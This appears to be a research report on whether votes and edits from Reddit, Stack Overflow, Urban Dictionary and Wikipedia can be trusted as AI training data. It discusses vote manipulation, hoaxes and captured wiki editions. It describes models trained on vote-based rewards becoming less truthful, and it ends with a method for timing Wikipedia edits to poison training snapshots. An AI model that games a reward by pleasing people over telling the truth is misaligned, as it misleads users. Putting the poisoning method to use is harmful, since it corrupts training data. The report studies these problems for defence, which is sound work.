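The volunteers may not be typical, and some posts consist only of a title. Still, OpenAI chose the web pages in GPT-2's training data by the scores of posts linking to them, and the finding suggests that many of the people who upvoted those posts had probably not read the pages. Preference pairs built from comments are less affected, since voters normally see a comment's text when they vote on it.

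A year later, *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) tested whether scores match what people like when they judge alone. An online game showed players two images from the same subreddit, with their titles but without their scores, and asked which they preferred. The game also asked them to guess which had done better on Reddit, mainly to keep it fun. The researchers collected 20,674 judgements on 400 pairs, about 50 for each, and treated the majority's choice as the true preference.

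Most players preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The result depended heavily on the gap between scores. When one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other in the bottom half, players preferred the higher-scoring one nearly 90% of the time, though few pairs had such a wide gap, so this figure rests on a small sample. Among images in the top quarter, differences in score were not useful for predicting which image players would prefer.

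Part of the mismatch exists because tastes differ. Players agreed strongly on only about a tenth of the pairs, and no voting system could recover a shared preference that does not exist. The game also tested what people like, using pictures of pets and landscapes, rather than what is true. To judge factual content, someone has to check the content itself.

### Code that works but is not safe

Stack Overflow looks like the best case for voting, because readers can run an answer and see whether it solves their problem. Security is harder to judge this way, since insecure code often still runs. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined answers from 2008 to 2017 containing security-related Java code. They used software to find code that appeared in several places, then labelled the copies by hand against a list of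 known mistakes, such as obsolete encryption methods or keys that are too short.

Of the 1,429 relevant answers, 644 (45%) contained insecure code. Answers accepted by the person who asked the question were insecure at about the same rate (239 of 536). About a third of answers from users with at least 20,000 reputation points were also insecure.

Readers could not reliably tell secure answers from insecure ones by score either. Insecure answers averaged 14 points and secure ones 5, but the difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.97), so a few very popular insecure answers probably account for it. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* found in 2017 that insecure answers scored low, which is more encouraging, but it looked only at code that had ended up in Android apps.

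Fischer and colleagues' main explanation is that insecure code is often the quickest way to make an error go away. When a program connects to a website, it checks a certificate that proves the site's identity, and it stops with an error if the check fails. A popular answer is to make the program accept every certificate. The error disappears and the reader votes the answer up, but an attacker can now impersonate the site. The largest group of near-identical insecure snippets contained 32 answers of this kind. Askers accepted 13 of them, and 25 carried no warning in the answer or its comments.

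Some answers were reasonable when people voted for them but became unsafe later, and they keep their old votes. In 2012, attackers exploited a weakness in MD5, a method of computing a digital fingerprint for data, yet the number of answers using it peaked in 2014. The 45% figure can't be generalised to Stack Overflow as a whole, because the sample covered one language and one kind of mistake, and favoured code that people had copied and viewed more than most.

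Newer data gives little reason to think users clean up old answers. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six earlier security studies on more recent copies of the site. Four gave markedly different results, but the two on Java cryptography held up, perhaps because it takes a specialist to notice and fix cryptography mistakes. In another of the six, on C and C++ code, a program that scans for weaknesses flagged 30,254 snippets, of which 80.6% had never been revised.

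Readers raise security problems in the comments. Jallow and Bugiel counted about 3.1 million posts with at least one security-relevant comment, but only 98,139 of these (3%) also had an edit whose description mentioned security. The true share must be higher, because most editors leave no description. Even so, a dataset builder who copies answers and scores without the comments will miss many of the warnings.

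Scores influence what people do with the code in an answer. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites earlier research in which scores, reputation and accepted-answer ticks misled users into following insecure advice.

### Training a model to win Reddit votes

If votes reward something other than accuracy, a model that learns from them might become less accurate. Scott and Roberts (2026) tested this in *KARMA*. They collected about 400,000 comments on 80,000 Reddit posts from 14,000 communities and labelled a comment "rewarding" if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to. A reply with 40 points under a comment with 100 therefore counted as rewarding, while one with 400 points under a comment with 1,100 did not.

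Next they trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model to predict the label from the text of the conversation, without the subreddit name, the author or the time of posting. It predicted the label correctly for about 71% of comments outside its training data. They then used it to train six language models, ranging from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, to write replies that it scored highly.

Scott and Roberts did this in two ways. In one condition the models replied to prompts from UltraChat, a curated collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and in the other they replied to Reddit conversations. The UltraChat condition matters more, because Reddit could affect those models only through the reward model's scores.

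The researchers measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Before | After training on chatbot prompts | After training on Reddit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama 8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
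| Pythia 1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

In the paper's table, all six models became less truthful when they trained on chatbot prompts. With Reddit prompts, the three Pythia models became more truthful and the other three became less truthful. The Pythia results contradict the abstract, which states that factuality fell in all conditions.

Scott and Roberts use the chatbot condition to argue that the votes caused the decline. If false or careless Reddit comments had caused it, taking them out of the prompts should have prevented it. The decline remained, so they conclude that the reward itself favours replies that please people over replies that are true. They also considered whether the training had made the models forget things. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by at most one percentage point in this condition, which they take as evidence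 against forgetting.

That argument has a gap because the researchers did not train any models with a reward unrelated to Reddit, such as one learned from shuffled labels. Without that comparison, the decline might be a side effect of this kind of training, whatever the reward. The MMLU check is also of little use for the Pythia models. Before training, they scored between 20% and 25% on the exam, where guessing gets 25%, so they had almost no knowledge to lose.

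The Pythia results give another reason to doubt the measure. After training on Reddit prompts, the 70-million and 1-billion-parameter versions finished at −5.435 and −5.436, although they had started almost six points apart. Two models of such different sizes are unlikely to have become equally truthful. The training may have pushed both into similar, degenerate output that happens to score well. The experiment shows that truthfulness scores can fall without Reddit text in the prompts, but not that Reddit's votes cause the fall.

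The benefits were small too. All six models improved at recognising humour in both conditions, and Scott and Roberts report that the gains were statistically significant, but the best score was 0.535 on a test where guessing gives about 0.5. Toxic output fell in five of the six models after training on chatbot prompts, which fits the finding from Urban Dictionary that voters mildly disfavour abuse.

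Scott and Roberts also built a second reward model that was given each comment's subreddit and posting time. It predicted votes better than the first, but training with it gave worse results. Falcon 1B's toxicity score fell from 0.058 to 0.041 with the original reward model and rose to 0.100 with the new one. Part of any Reddit score reflects where and when somebody posted, and a reward model can learn that without learning what makes a good reply.

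### Why Stack Exchange votes have worked better

By contrast, Alibaba's reward models got better at spotting errors as they were trained on more Stack Exchange votes.

One likely reason is that people on the two sites vote for different things. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) studied 16,000 comments from 80 popular subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, all with scores in the top 5% of their subreddit. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, name up to three qualities that might explain each comment's success. It gave humour as a reason for 51% of the comments from 2016 and 34% from 2022. Humour appeared in every subreddit in 2016 and in all but r/legaladvice in 2022. Accuracy was not among the widely shared values in 2016, and in 2022 it appeared in between 20 and 60 of the 80 subreddits.

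A model assigned these labels, and two human checkers judged 77% of them correct in a sample of 160 comments. The researchers did not label low-scoring comments the same way, so those may contain just as many jokes. Still, the pattern would explain KARMA's weak results. A reward model trained on 14,000 communities at once will learn what most of them have in common, which is more likely to be a liking for relatable jokes than for correct facts.

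On Stack Overflow, by contrast, many voters arrive with the same error message as the asker, try the code, and see whether it works. The site has also long required a little reputation before a user may vote, which keeps out some passers-by. In Muchnik's experiment, there was no herding on technology stories, which hints that people may rely less on others' votes when they can judge for themselves, although that was a different site.

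This contrast is easy to overstate, because the two projects differ in much more than the source of their votes. Alibaba's largest reward model was 72 times the size of KARMA's and was trained on far more data. In Wang and colleagues' like-for-like comparison of the sites, Reddit came less than three points behind Stack Exchange on questions with a known answer. Reddit's votes can therefore carry some information about truth, at least when a builder compares two replies to the same question rather than a reply with its parent comment.

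Stack Exchange votes are also only as reliable as the tests voters can apply. A programmer can see that a fix removes an error but not that it leaves the connection open to attack, so an insecure fix earns the same upvote as a secure one. Voters have no test to run on matters of taste, which may be why extra votes did not help Alibaba's models on those questions.

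## How have votes been manipulated?

Researchers who cast fake votes as an experiment and marketers who boasted of buying them have revealed more about vote manipulation than the companies that run the sites. Much of this evidence is about ten years old, and Reddit and Stack Overflow have changed since then, but it still gives a good idea of how few votes manipulation can require.

### Urban Dictionary's suspended votes

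Aaron Peckham removed voting from Urban Dictionary in 2025 because the system had become "increasingly vulnerable to manipulation", he wrote on the site's blog on 23 November that year. He said that what worked in 1999 no longer did. Voting had returned that month with an anti-bot check.

Peckham said only that the system was open to manipulation, but he added that the site would choose "human authenticity over inflated numbers", which suggests that some counts were too high. He did not disclose how many false votes the site had received, which entries they affected, who cast them or whether the company had corrected the old counts.

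That last omission matters to anyone buying the data. Urban Dictionary sells its definitions back to 1999 with their vote counts, and a total of 900 upvotes could include any number from bots. A buyer who wanted only checked votes would need separate totals for the periods before and after the suspension. A subscriber to the company's live feed of new votes could start such a count, but the feed would not cover the previous 26 years.

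### Brigades and rumours of brigades

The anti-bot check does not stop real people from coordinating their votes. In December 2023, during the war in Gaza, Urban Dictionary users fought over "Israeled", a new word most of whose definitions criticised Israel. According to The Forward's *‘Israeled,’ a new Urban Dictionary word, becomes proxy battleground*, a message in some Jewish WhatsApp groups urged people to vote the definitions down and report them to moderators. By 29 December, the top definition had more than 9,000 upvotes and 17,000 downvotes.

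The message is good evidence that somebody tried to organise a brigade, but it doesn't show how many votes resulted. Many of the 17,000 downvotes may have come from people who found the page through news or social media and disliked what they read. It is also not known whether anyone organised the 9,000 upvotes. The one definition that favoured Israel also had more downvotes than upvotes, so both sides were voting against each other's entries.

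The top definition stayed first with a net score of about −8,000, so either every other definition scored even lower or Urban Dictionary did not rank by net score alone. A dataset builder who treated the first definition as the best would have picked one that nearly two thirds of voters had voted against.

The evidence for other supposed brigades is weaker. Jewish News' *‘Auschwitztistic’: Urban Dictionary under pressure over offensive Shoah entries* cites a definition of "Hillary Clinton" with 1,591 upvotes in its account of offensive material on the site. That score shows that the entry was popular, but a mostly young, male audience could have produced it without any coordination. Similarly, a fan club may have campaigned for a flattering definition of a pop star, or thousands of fans may have found the entry separately and upvoted it. It is hard to distinguish between these explanations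 without a message calling for votes or records of who voted and when.

### Fake accounts on Reddit

*Weapons of Mass Distraction* (Desai, Slaviero and Meer, 2014) describes a more direct test by the security firm Thinkst. The firm created about 50 Reddit accounts and used them to vote in r/netsec, a computer security forum with about 130,000 subscribers, and r/worldnews, which had more than 6 million.

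On r/netsec, the researchers' accounts could easily push a new post to the front page. On r/worldnews, 50 upvotes were not enough because too many other people were voting. Downvotes worked better there, and Vice reported that the researchers cut one post's score from 70 points to 30. They got their own post to the top only by upvoting it and downvoting its competitors at the same time.

Desai and colleagues then voted down every new article in both subreddits as it appeared. Users of r/worldnews noticed that something was wrong and speculated about who was responsible. The moderators of r/netsec discussed the problem more calmly and brought in Reddit's staff, but they identified only 20 of the 50 accounts. Desai and colleagues thought the accounts should have been much easier to spot, since they voted together and had been created at similar times.

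The experiment also harmed people who had not agreed to take part. People who had submitted real news to r/worldnews saw their posts disappear, and readers saw a list that Thinkst had altered. Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, had paid for the work to find out how fake accounts could influence public discussion. If the moderators had known about the test in advance, it would not have shown how they respond to a real attack, but that does not explain why Thinkst waited until the following year to tell them and apologise. Meer told Vice that reporting the results to the moderators "completely fell through the cracks".

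Researchers at the University of Zurich later drew a similar objection when they used bot accounts to argue with people on r/changemyview, a subreddit where users invite others to change their minds. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* considers that study worse than Facebook's earlier experiments on users' emotions, partly because the manipulation was so personal. Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, a higher proportion than the r/netsec moderators found, but the Zurich accounts wrote comments, which give readers more to notice than votes do.

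#### Votes for sale

Some commercial manipulators advertise their results. Hack PR, a public relations firm, described buying Reddit upvotes through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, to promote a Washington Times article about an idea it was publicising. According to the firm's account in The Next Web (2017), the post became the most popular on r/politics, and more than 50 media outlets covered the story within days. Each time a new article appeared, the firm posted it to Reddit and bought votes for it too. The firm had also sent the Reddit link to more than 20,000 media contacts, so the votes may not account for all the coverage, and a PR firm has reason to exaggerate its success.

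This kind of campaign can affect training data even if nobody involved has heard of language models. A link that reached the top of r/politics would have far exceeded the score of 3 that OpenAI required for pages in GPT-2's training data. The later articles could have qualified the same way, so one publicity campaign could have added dozens of pages.

Two journalists spent just under $200 on Reddit accounts to promote a fake news story they had submitted to r/UnitedKingdom, according to SiliconANGLE (2016). Cryptocurrency promoters have also used sock puppets. In Vice's *Inside a Reddit Sockpuppet Operation*, moderators described a person who tried to recruit influential users to help promote posts, and one moderator shared documents outlining the operation.

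While studying Disqus, a comment system used by many news sites, Thinkst also found an operation run by someone else. Votes affect the order of comments on Disqus, and sock puppets were voting for one another's comments to move them up the page. Desai and colleagues confirmed 186 of these accounts, which had posted 7,269 comments in four months, mainly on the sites of CNN, Al Jazeera and the Jerusalem Post. The researchers could not establish who ran the accounts.

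### Voting rings on Stack Overflow

People who manipulate votes on Stack Overflow usually do it to gain reputation points, which give users more powers on the site and can impress employers. Friends therefore have a reason to vote for one another even if they do not care which answer readers see.

Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, studied what users and moderators had reported about such schemes. In March 2018 they searched two of the network's discussion sites for "voting ring", which returned 8,551 posts, and read a random sample of 1,697. Only 74 of these described a specific kind of fraud. The researchers sorted them into six types:

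- voting rings;
- bounty gaming, in which users misuse the points that an asker can offer as a reward;
- revenge voting against someone who has, for example, criticised a post;
- badge hunting, in which users stage a bad question and a good answer to win an award;
- trivial edits made for points;
- closing rings, in which users act together to get someone's questions closed.

Voting rings came up most often, but the researchers had searched for that phrase, so the sample was bound to contain more posts about them than about any other type of fraud. The researchers conclude that voting rings are the most common type, but the study is better evidence of what these schemes look like than of how common each one is.

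One report described many students from a single university who had created dozens of accounts to post poor questions, answer them with mostly plagiarised text and vote for those posts. In another case, the moderator Brad Larson told a user that he had deleted the user's account for taking part in a ring that was "propping up low-quality or incorrect content". Deleting the account cancelled its votes. Some of the user's friends kept their accounts because they had made more valuable contributions, but they received a warning and Stack Exchange employees cancelled their votes by hand.

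Larson's case is the most relevant to model builders because the ring had raised the scores of wrong answers. If a builder had copied the site before Larson acted, some of those wrong answers would have appeared as the better answer in the preference pairs.

Revenge voting can cause the same kind of error by lowering scores. One user reported four waves of downvotes, two of them large and two small enough to attract little attention. The attacker targeted three or four of the user's highest-rated questions. If the targets had been answers, a few downvotes could have moved a good answer below a worse one.

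Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also wrote programs to find suspicious accounts, for instance by looking for small groups who mostly answered each other. Stack Overflow had taken reputation away from about 60–80% of the users these programs flagged, though many users remained active after losing reputation several times. It had often penalised only one or two members of a suspicious group. The researchers infer that the others had escaped detection, but some may have been innocent colleagues or classmates who answered each other's questions. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Stack Overflow's public data doesn't show who cast each vote.

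### Why early votes count most

A new post has few votes, so each one makes a large difference to its score and position. Later voters then tend to add to an early lead, as Muchnik's experiment found. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's r/popular feed, suggests that the feed still works partly this way, with a ranking probably based on a post's age, its upvotes and how quickly it attracts comments.

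Early downvotes can hide a post before honest voters find it. Thinkst's researchers noted that once a post's score falls below the level at which users see it, it is much less likely to attract genuine upvotes.

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) measured the effect of a single vote on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program randomly gave 93,019 new posts and 96,486 new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and recorded the scores four days later. The researchers subtracted their own vote before comparing the scores.

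| One extra vote | Average effect on final score |
|---|---|
| Upvote on a post | +11.02% |
| Downvote on a post | −5.15% |
| Upvote on a comment | No significant change |
| Downvote on a comment | −37.4% |

Posts with the extra upvote were also 24.6% more likely to reach a score of at least 2,000. The large effect on downvoted comments probably arose because Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, so one downvote could hide a comment in a busy thread. In Muchnik's experiment on another news site, which showed newer comments first regardless of score, a downvote had no lasting effect.

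Timing mattered less than the researchers expected. They delayed some votes by up to an hour, which made little difference for posts. For comments, the effect weakened with delays beyond about half an hour. An "early" vote on a post can therefore come at any time in the first hour, and perhaps later, since the experiment did not test longer delays.

### How many votes change the outcome

Most posts and comments on Reddit get so few votes that even a small group can outweigh them. In Glenski and Weninger's data, at least half of the posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and most comments received no votes. A link with a score of 2 needed only one more upvote to meet OpenAI's threshold of 3.

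The researchers' own upvotes may have added pages to AI training data. OpenWebText2, the public successor to OpenAI's collection, covers the months of the experiment. Any of their roughly 31,000 upvotes that raised a link's score from 2 to 3 could have admitted the linked page to the dataset.

The table below shows how many coordinated votes are needed under the training rules described earlier, assuming that the site counts every vote and nobody else reacts. A new Reddit post or comment starts at 1 because Reddit counts the author's own vote. The last column applies when each account votes for one answer and against its rival, which changes the gap between their scores by two.

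| Training rule | Scores before | Upvotes needed | Accounts needed if each votes on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page enters at a score of 3 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Thread qualifies when its best comment reaches 5 | 1 | 4 | – |
| Only the top answer counts | 31 and 4 | 28 | 14 |
| Only the top answer counts | 3 and 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Preference pair, Alibaba's rule | 12 and 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Preference pair, Anthropic's rule | 12 and 9 | 13 | 2 |

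If the leading answer is ahead by *d* votes, another answer needs *d* + 1 upvotes to overtake it. If each account also downvotes the leading answer, the number of accounts needed falls to half of *d*, rounded down, plus one. The total number of voters doesn't affect these figures, but a well-liked answer with many voters usually has a large lead, while an answer with few votes can't have one.

Anthropic rounded its scores, which makes a preference label harder to reverse than under Alibaba's rule but makes the pair easier to remove. Under Anthropic's formula, an answer with 12 net votes scores 4 and one with 9 scores 3. Two upvotes bring the weaker answer to 11, which also scores 4, and the tied pair drops out of the dataset. The asker could also create the tie by accepting the weaker answer, without any votes. Reversing the label with upvotes alone takes 13, because every total from 11 to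 21 scores 4. Under Alibaba's rule, three upvotes produce a tie and a fourth reverses the label.

Voters can exploit a threshold just as easily to keep a page out. If a link has a score of exactly 3, one downvote excludes the page, unless another post links to it.

These numbers are small because each one concerns a single item, which has little influence on a model. Changing a model's general behaviour would require moving many items, and moderators would have more chances to notice the larger campaign. The easiest target is a narrow subject with few answers and few voters.

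### What happens when voters leave

The decline in new questions on Stack Overflow has continued since July. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), a German report, counted 969 in September 2026, less than 0.5% of the 2014 peak. The figures depend on the date of the query. For July 2026, PPC Land (2026) reported 1,442 questions, while KIberblick later found 1,175. The site's public database also omits deleted questions, which probably makes the 2014 peak look lower than it was.

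Fewer voters would make manipulation easier. Suppose honest voters prefer one answer to another by two to one. If they cast 30 upvotes, the scores are 20 and 10, and a voting ring needs 11 votes to reverse the order. If they cast only three, the scores are 2 and 1, and the ring needs two.

It is less certain whether this has happened on Stack Overflow, because the recent figures count questions, not votes. If the number of questions has fallen faster than the number of voters, each remaining question may even get more attention than before. But in 2023, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are reports of StackOverflow’s fall greatly exaggerated?* described an analysis of the site's internal statistics that showed votes falling along with visits and questions.

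The site is also losing the people best placed to correct a false score. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that high-reputation users were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). These users can recognise a wrong answer, and many can close questions or delete bad answers. Meanwhile, Stack Overflow's free votes let newcomers vote without the reputation they once needed.

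With only 969 new questions a month, or about 32 a day, the remaining moderators should easily notice a group of strangers who keep praising each other's answers. They are much less able to watch the archive of roughly 36 million answers. A voting ring could add a few votes to an old, obscure answer long after the people who first judged it have left, and the new score would appear in the next snapshot.

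## How do fabricated and coordinated entries survive in wikis?

A false wiki entry has to get past the volunteers who check new pages and then past any reader who knows better. On the English Wikipedia, most invented articles are caught within an hour. Those that last tend to look like ordinary articles, deal with subjects few people know, or appear in a language edition with hardly any editors. Even a false edit that lasts only minutes can end up in training data if a snapshot is taken during that time.

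### How long hoaxes last

*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 hoax articles from the English Wikipedia. It counted an article as a hoax if an editor had flagged it as fabricated and other editors had then agreed to delete it. Volunteers checked 80% of new articles within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. The study measured the time from that first check until somebody flagged the hoax.

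| Time since the first check | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | about 99% |

Detection slowed sharply after the first hour. A hoax that survived a day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. One likely reason is that volunteers check new articles systematically, whereas an old article gets checked only if a reader happens to doubt it.

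The one in a hundred that stayed up for more than a year amounts to about 200 invented articles. The true number is probably higher, because the study could count only hoaxes that someone eventually found. It also left out false statements inside genuine articles, such as the claim that people had once suspected the journalist John Seigenthaler of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations. Wikipedia has no tag for one false fact in a mostly correct article, so researchers cannot easily collect such cases. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) repeats the survival figures seven years later and notes that little is known about hoaxes, despite much research on vandalism.

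Hoaxes that lasted at least a week had a median of three views a day, although 24 hoaxes collected more than 10,000 views each. Low readership limits the harm to readers, but it does not keep a page out of training data, because a snapshot of the wiki includes rarely visited articles too.

### What the survivors had in common

Kumar and colleagues then studied 301 successful hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month and drawn at least five views a day. They compared these with hoaxes that volunteers had caught at the first check and with genuine articles from the same dates.

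| | Genuine articles | Successful hoaxes | Hoaxes caught at the first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 134 | 105 |
| Median links to other Wikipedia articles | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Average share of plain text, as opposed to formatting | 58% | 71% | 92% |
| Title already appeared in another article | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Author had registered within the past hour | about 3% | 25% | 60% |

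Successful hoaxes were longer than usual, and their creators added links, references and information boxes. Some hoaxers also seem to have mentioned their subject in other articles beforehand. In 24% of cases, the first mention of a successful hoax in another article appeared less than an hour before the hoax itself, compared with under 5% for genuine articles. Users who had not logged in added 45% of the first mentions of successful hoaxes but only 19% of those for genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these anonymous users were the hoaxers, though they could not verify it.

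Some careless hoaxes also lasted for years. "Jar'Edo Wens", a supposed Australian Aboriginal god, had a two-sentence article with no sources. It lasted from May 2005 to March 2015, and at least one nonfiction book listed the god as real. Wikipedia began patrolling new articles in November 2007, so this one never had to pass that check. By contrast, an article on the invented "Bicholim conflict" was so elaborate that editors gave it "good article" status, which it kept for about five years.

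### One author and 206 articles

The pages that a genuine article links to usually link to one another as well, because they belong to the same subject. This pattern was harder to fake than length or formatting, and the pages that successful hoaxes linked to were less connected to one another. An author on the Chinese Wikipedia got around this by writing linked pages as well.

According to Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*, a user named Zhemao created 206 articles over more than ten years and contributed to hundreds more, adding several million words of invented history. She began in 2010 with stories about a real Qing dynasty official and moved to Russian history in 2012. Her best-known invention was a silver mine at Kashin, a real Russian town, where 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen supposedly worked. In her account, princes of Tver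 and dukes of Moscow fought a series of wars over the mine from 1305 to 1485. Tver and Moscow really were rivals, which made the invented battles easier to believe.

Zhemao also falsely presented herself as a diplomat's daughter with a degree in Russian history, and ran at least four sock puppets that lent one another credibility. Another editor gave her an award for her work in early 2022. After her exposure, she wrote that she was a housewife with a high-school education. She could not read her Russian sources properly, so she used machine translations, filled the gaps from her imagination, and then wrote more articles to support the first ones.

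In June 2022 a fantasy novelist known as Yifan, looking for story ideas, noticed that the Russian Wikipedia's articles on the same events were shorter or did not exist. A footnote about medieval mining led to a paper on automated mining in the 21st century. Anyone could have made these checks at any time in the previous decade, but it took a reader who cared about medieval Tver and was willing to follow the footnotes.

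Editors deleted most of the articles within weeks and reverted her changes to others, but they kept a few entries that other contributors had improved. They warned in a notice that affected entries might remain and that the false information might have spread to other platforms. By then the Chinese version of one of her articles, on Soviet deportations of Chinese people, had earned "featured" status, and editors had translated it into English, Arabic and Russian. A model builder checking a claim in several languages could have found the same author's work each time.

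### Editions that almost nobody can check

In the largest failure on the Scots Wikipedia, an American teenager who did not speak Scots created more than 20,000 articles before a Reddit user drew attention to them in August 2020. The articles invented no events, but they were mostly English with altered spellings and ignored Scots grammar and vocabulary. Rivero (2020) reported in *The Scots Wikipedia page scandal highlights AI’s data problem* that the teenager had written most of the edition, while other accounts put the share at about a third.

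These articles might have given a reader the correct population of a town, but their Scots was wrong throughout, and a language model learns how Scots works from such text. Rivero raised this problem at the time, pointing out that developers train many language models on millions of Wikipedia articles.

The teenager apparently meant well, and the edition had too few fluent editors to notice. It shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021 as volunteers deleted the bad ones. By November 2026 it had 34,043 articles and three administrators (the volunteers who can delete pages and block accounts), or more than 11,000 articles per administrator.

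#### Machine translation makes this easier

The teenager needed years to produce those articles, but a person with translation software can now produce similar text in a language they cannot read. Volunteers working on four African languages estimated that between 40% and 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated portions. These estimates by volunteers and journalists give only a rough idea of the scale.

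The Greenlandic edition did not recover. Wikimedia's Language Committee agreed to close it after finding that most articles were short or unintelligible and that translation tools had frequently produced nonsense. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them had contributed in two decades, according to the decision reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Closing the edition prevents further damage, but snapshots that builders have already downloaded still contain the nonsense.

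Bad text can also lead to more bad text in small-language Wikipedias. Developers of translation software have little Greenlandic or Inuktitut text to train on, so Wikipedia makes up a large part of it. If an earlier translation program produced that text, the next program learns its mistakes, and well-meaning users paste the new output back into Wikipedia.

Larger editions have the same problem but more people to deal with it. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors restricted some contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI. Their translations contained swapped sources, unsourced sentences and paragraphs that cited unrelated material, as Zhemao's footnote on mining did. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia banned editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to translate them from other editions.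 This exception is less risky where many editors can read the result.

### When the administrators are part of the problem

Croatian Wikipedia had fluent editors, but a small group of them had de facto control of it from at least 2011 to 2020, according to an evaluation that the Wikimedia Foundation published in 2021. The group included administrators, who used their powers against editors who disagreed. Articles on the Second World War and other national subjects came to reflect the views of Croatia's radical right.

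On most of Wikipedia, a revert is modest evidence that the restored text is better, which is why Anthropic's researchers could turn reverts into preference pairs. But on a captured edition, attempts to correct an article are themselves reverted. Preference pairs from Croatian reverts of that period would often have marked the distorted version as better, and the text would have looked well tested because it had persisted for years.

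### Coordinated editing and the arguments about it

Organisers cannot easily take over the whole English Wikipedia, but they can bring supporters into a particular dispute. Wikipedia calls this canvassing when the people recruited are likely to take one side. Canvassing resembles the WhatsApp appeal over "Israeled" on Urban Dictionary, except that the recruits argue and edit instead of voting.

In June 2026 Wikipedia editors indefinitely banned Larry Sanger, a co-founder of the site who has criticised it for more than a decade as biased towards the left. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'* reports that editors had concluded he was calling on followers elsewhere to influence the site's content. The closing statement of their discussion, quoted in Slashdot's summary under the same title, found a "clear consensus" for the ban. Editors also said that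 Sanger had ignored an earlier warning.

Sanger replied that the ban proved Wikipedia suppresses ideological diversity. Editors kept arguing about the ban in comments under The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper. One accused Sanger of also calling for all administrators' identities to be exposed, which could endanger people in repressive countries. Another objected that calling for something and getting it are "two vastly different things". The record supports the finding that most participants thought Sanger had broken the canvassing rule. It does not show which articles, if any, changed as a result, or settle whether Wikipedia leans left.

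The ban came from a community discussion. In the most contested subject area, the Arab–Israeli conflict, cases often reach the Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers that rules on editors' conduct. It has acted against people on both sides:

- In January 2024, a motion on Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard* described an effort by one or more banned editors, since at least October 2023, to recruit others to make edits and join discussions in support of a pro-Israel view.
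- In April 2025, the committee banned two editors for misconduct outside the site after reviewing a 244-page dossier about a Tech for Palestine group on the chat service Discord. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) had published the dossier itself, and quoted editors who called the decision "toothless".

The committee, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post, also accused pro-Palestine editors of encouraging others to "game" the 500-edit minimum for editing disputed subjects. An editor can do that by making hundreds of trivial changes elsewhere, such as adding commas, before turning to the disputed articles. The committee has since created a sanction that makes this less useful. Editors under the sanction may make no more than a third of their edits in any 30-day period to articles, drafts and discussion pages on the conflict (Bri, 2025, *Palestine-Israel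 articles 5 has closed*).

The bans in the 2025 case were for conduct such as insults, repeated reverts and misrepresented sources, and did not address the content of articles, as The Jerusalem Post noted. A banned editor's sentences therefore stay in place, where they can end up in training data, until someone changes them. Many may be accurate and properly sourced, but the editors may have been biased in choosing which facts to include, and a quick check for false statements would not find that.

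### A false edit that lasts only minutes

All the cases so far involve text that stayed on a wiki for months or years, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker may not need so long. Wikipedia forbids bulk crawling of the live site and offers snapshots for download instead. A snapshot keeps text that editors later revert, so an attacker who adds a false sentence just before the snapshot is taken needs it to last only minutes.

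#### Predicting when Wikimedia will copy a page

At the time of the study, Wikimedia started a snapshot of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in order of ID number. The snapshot took nearly a day, so the attacker had to know when a program would reach a particular article.

Wikimedia published the start time, and the programs ran at almost the same speed each time. If one of them had reached an article nine hours after the start of the previous snapshot, it would probably reach it about nine hours after the start of the next:

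predicted copy time = start of the new snapshot + (copy time in the previous snapshot − start of the previous snapshot)

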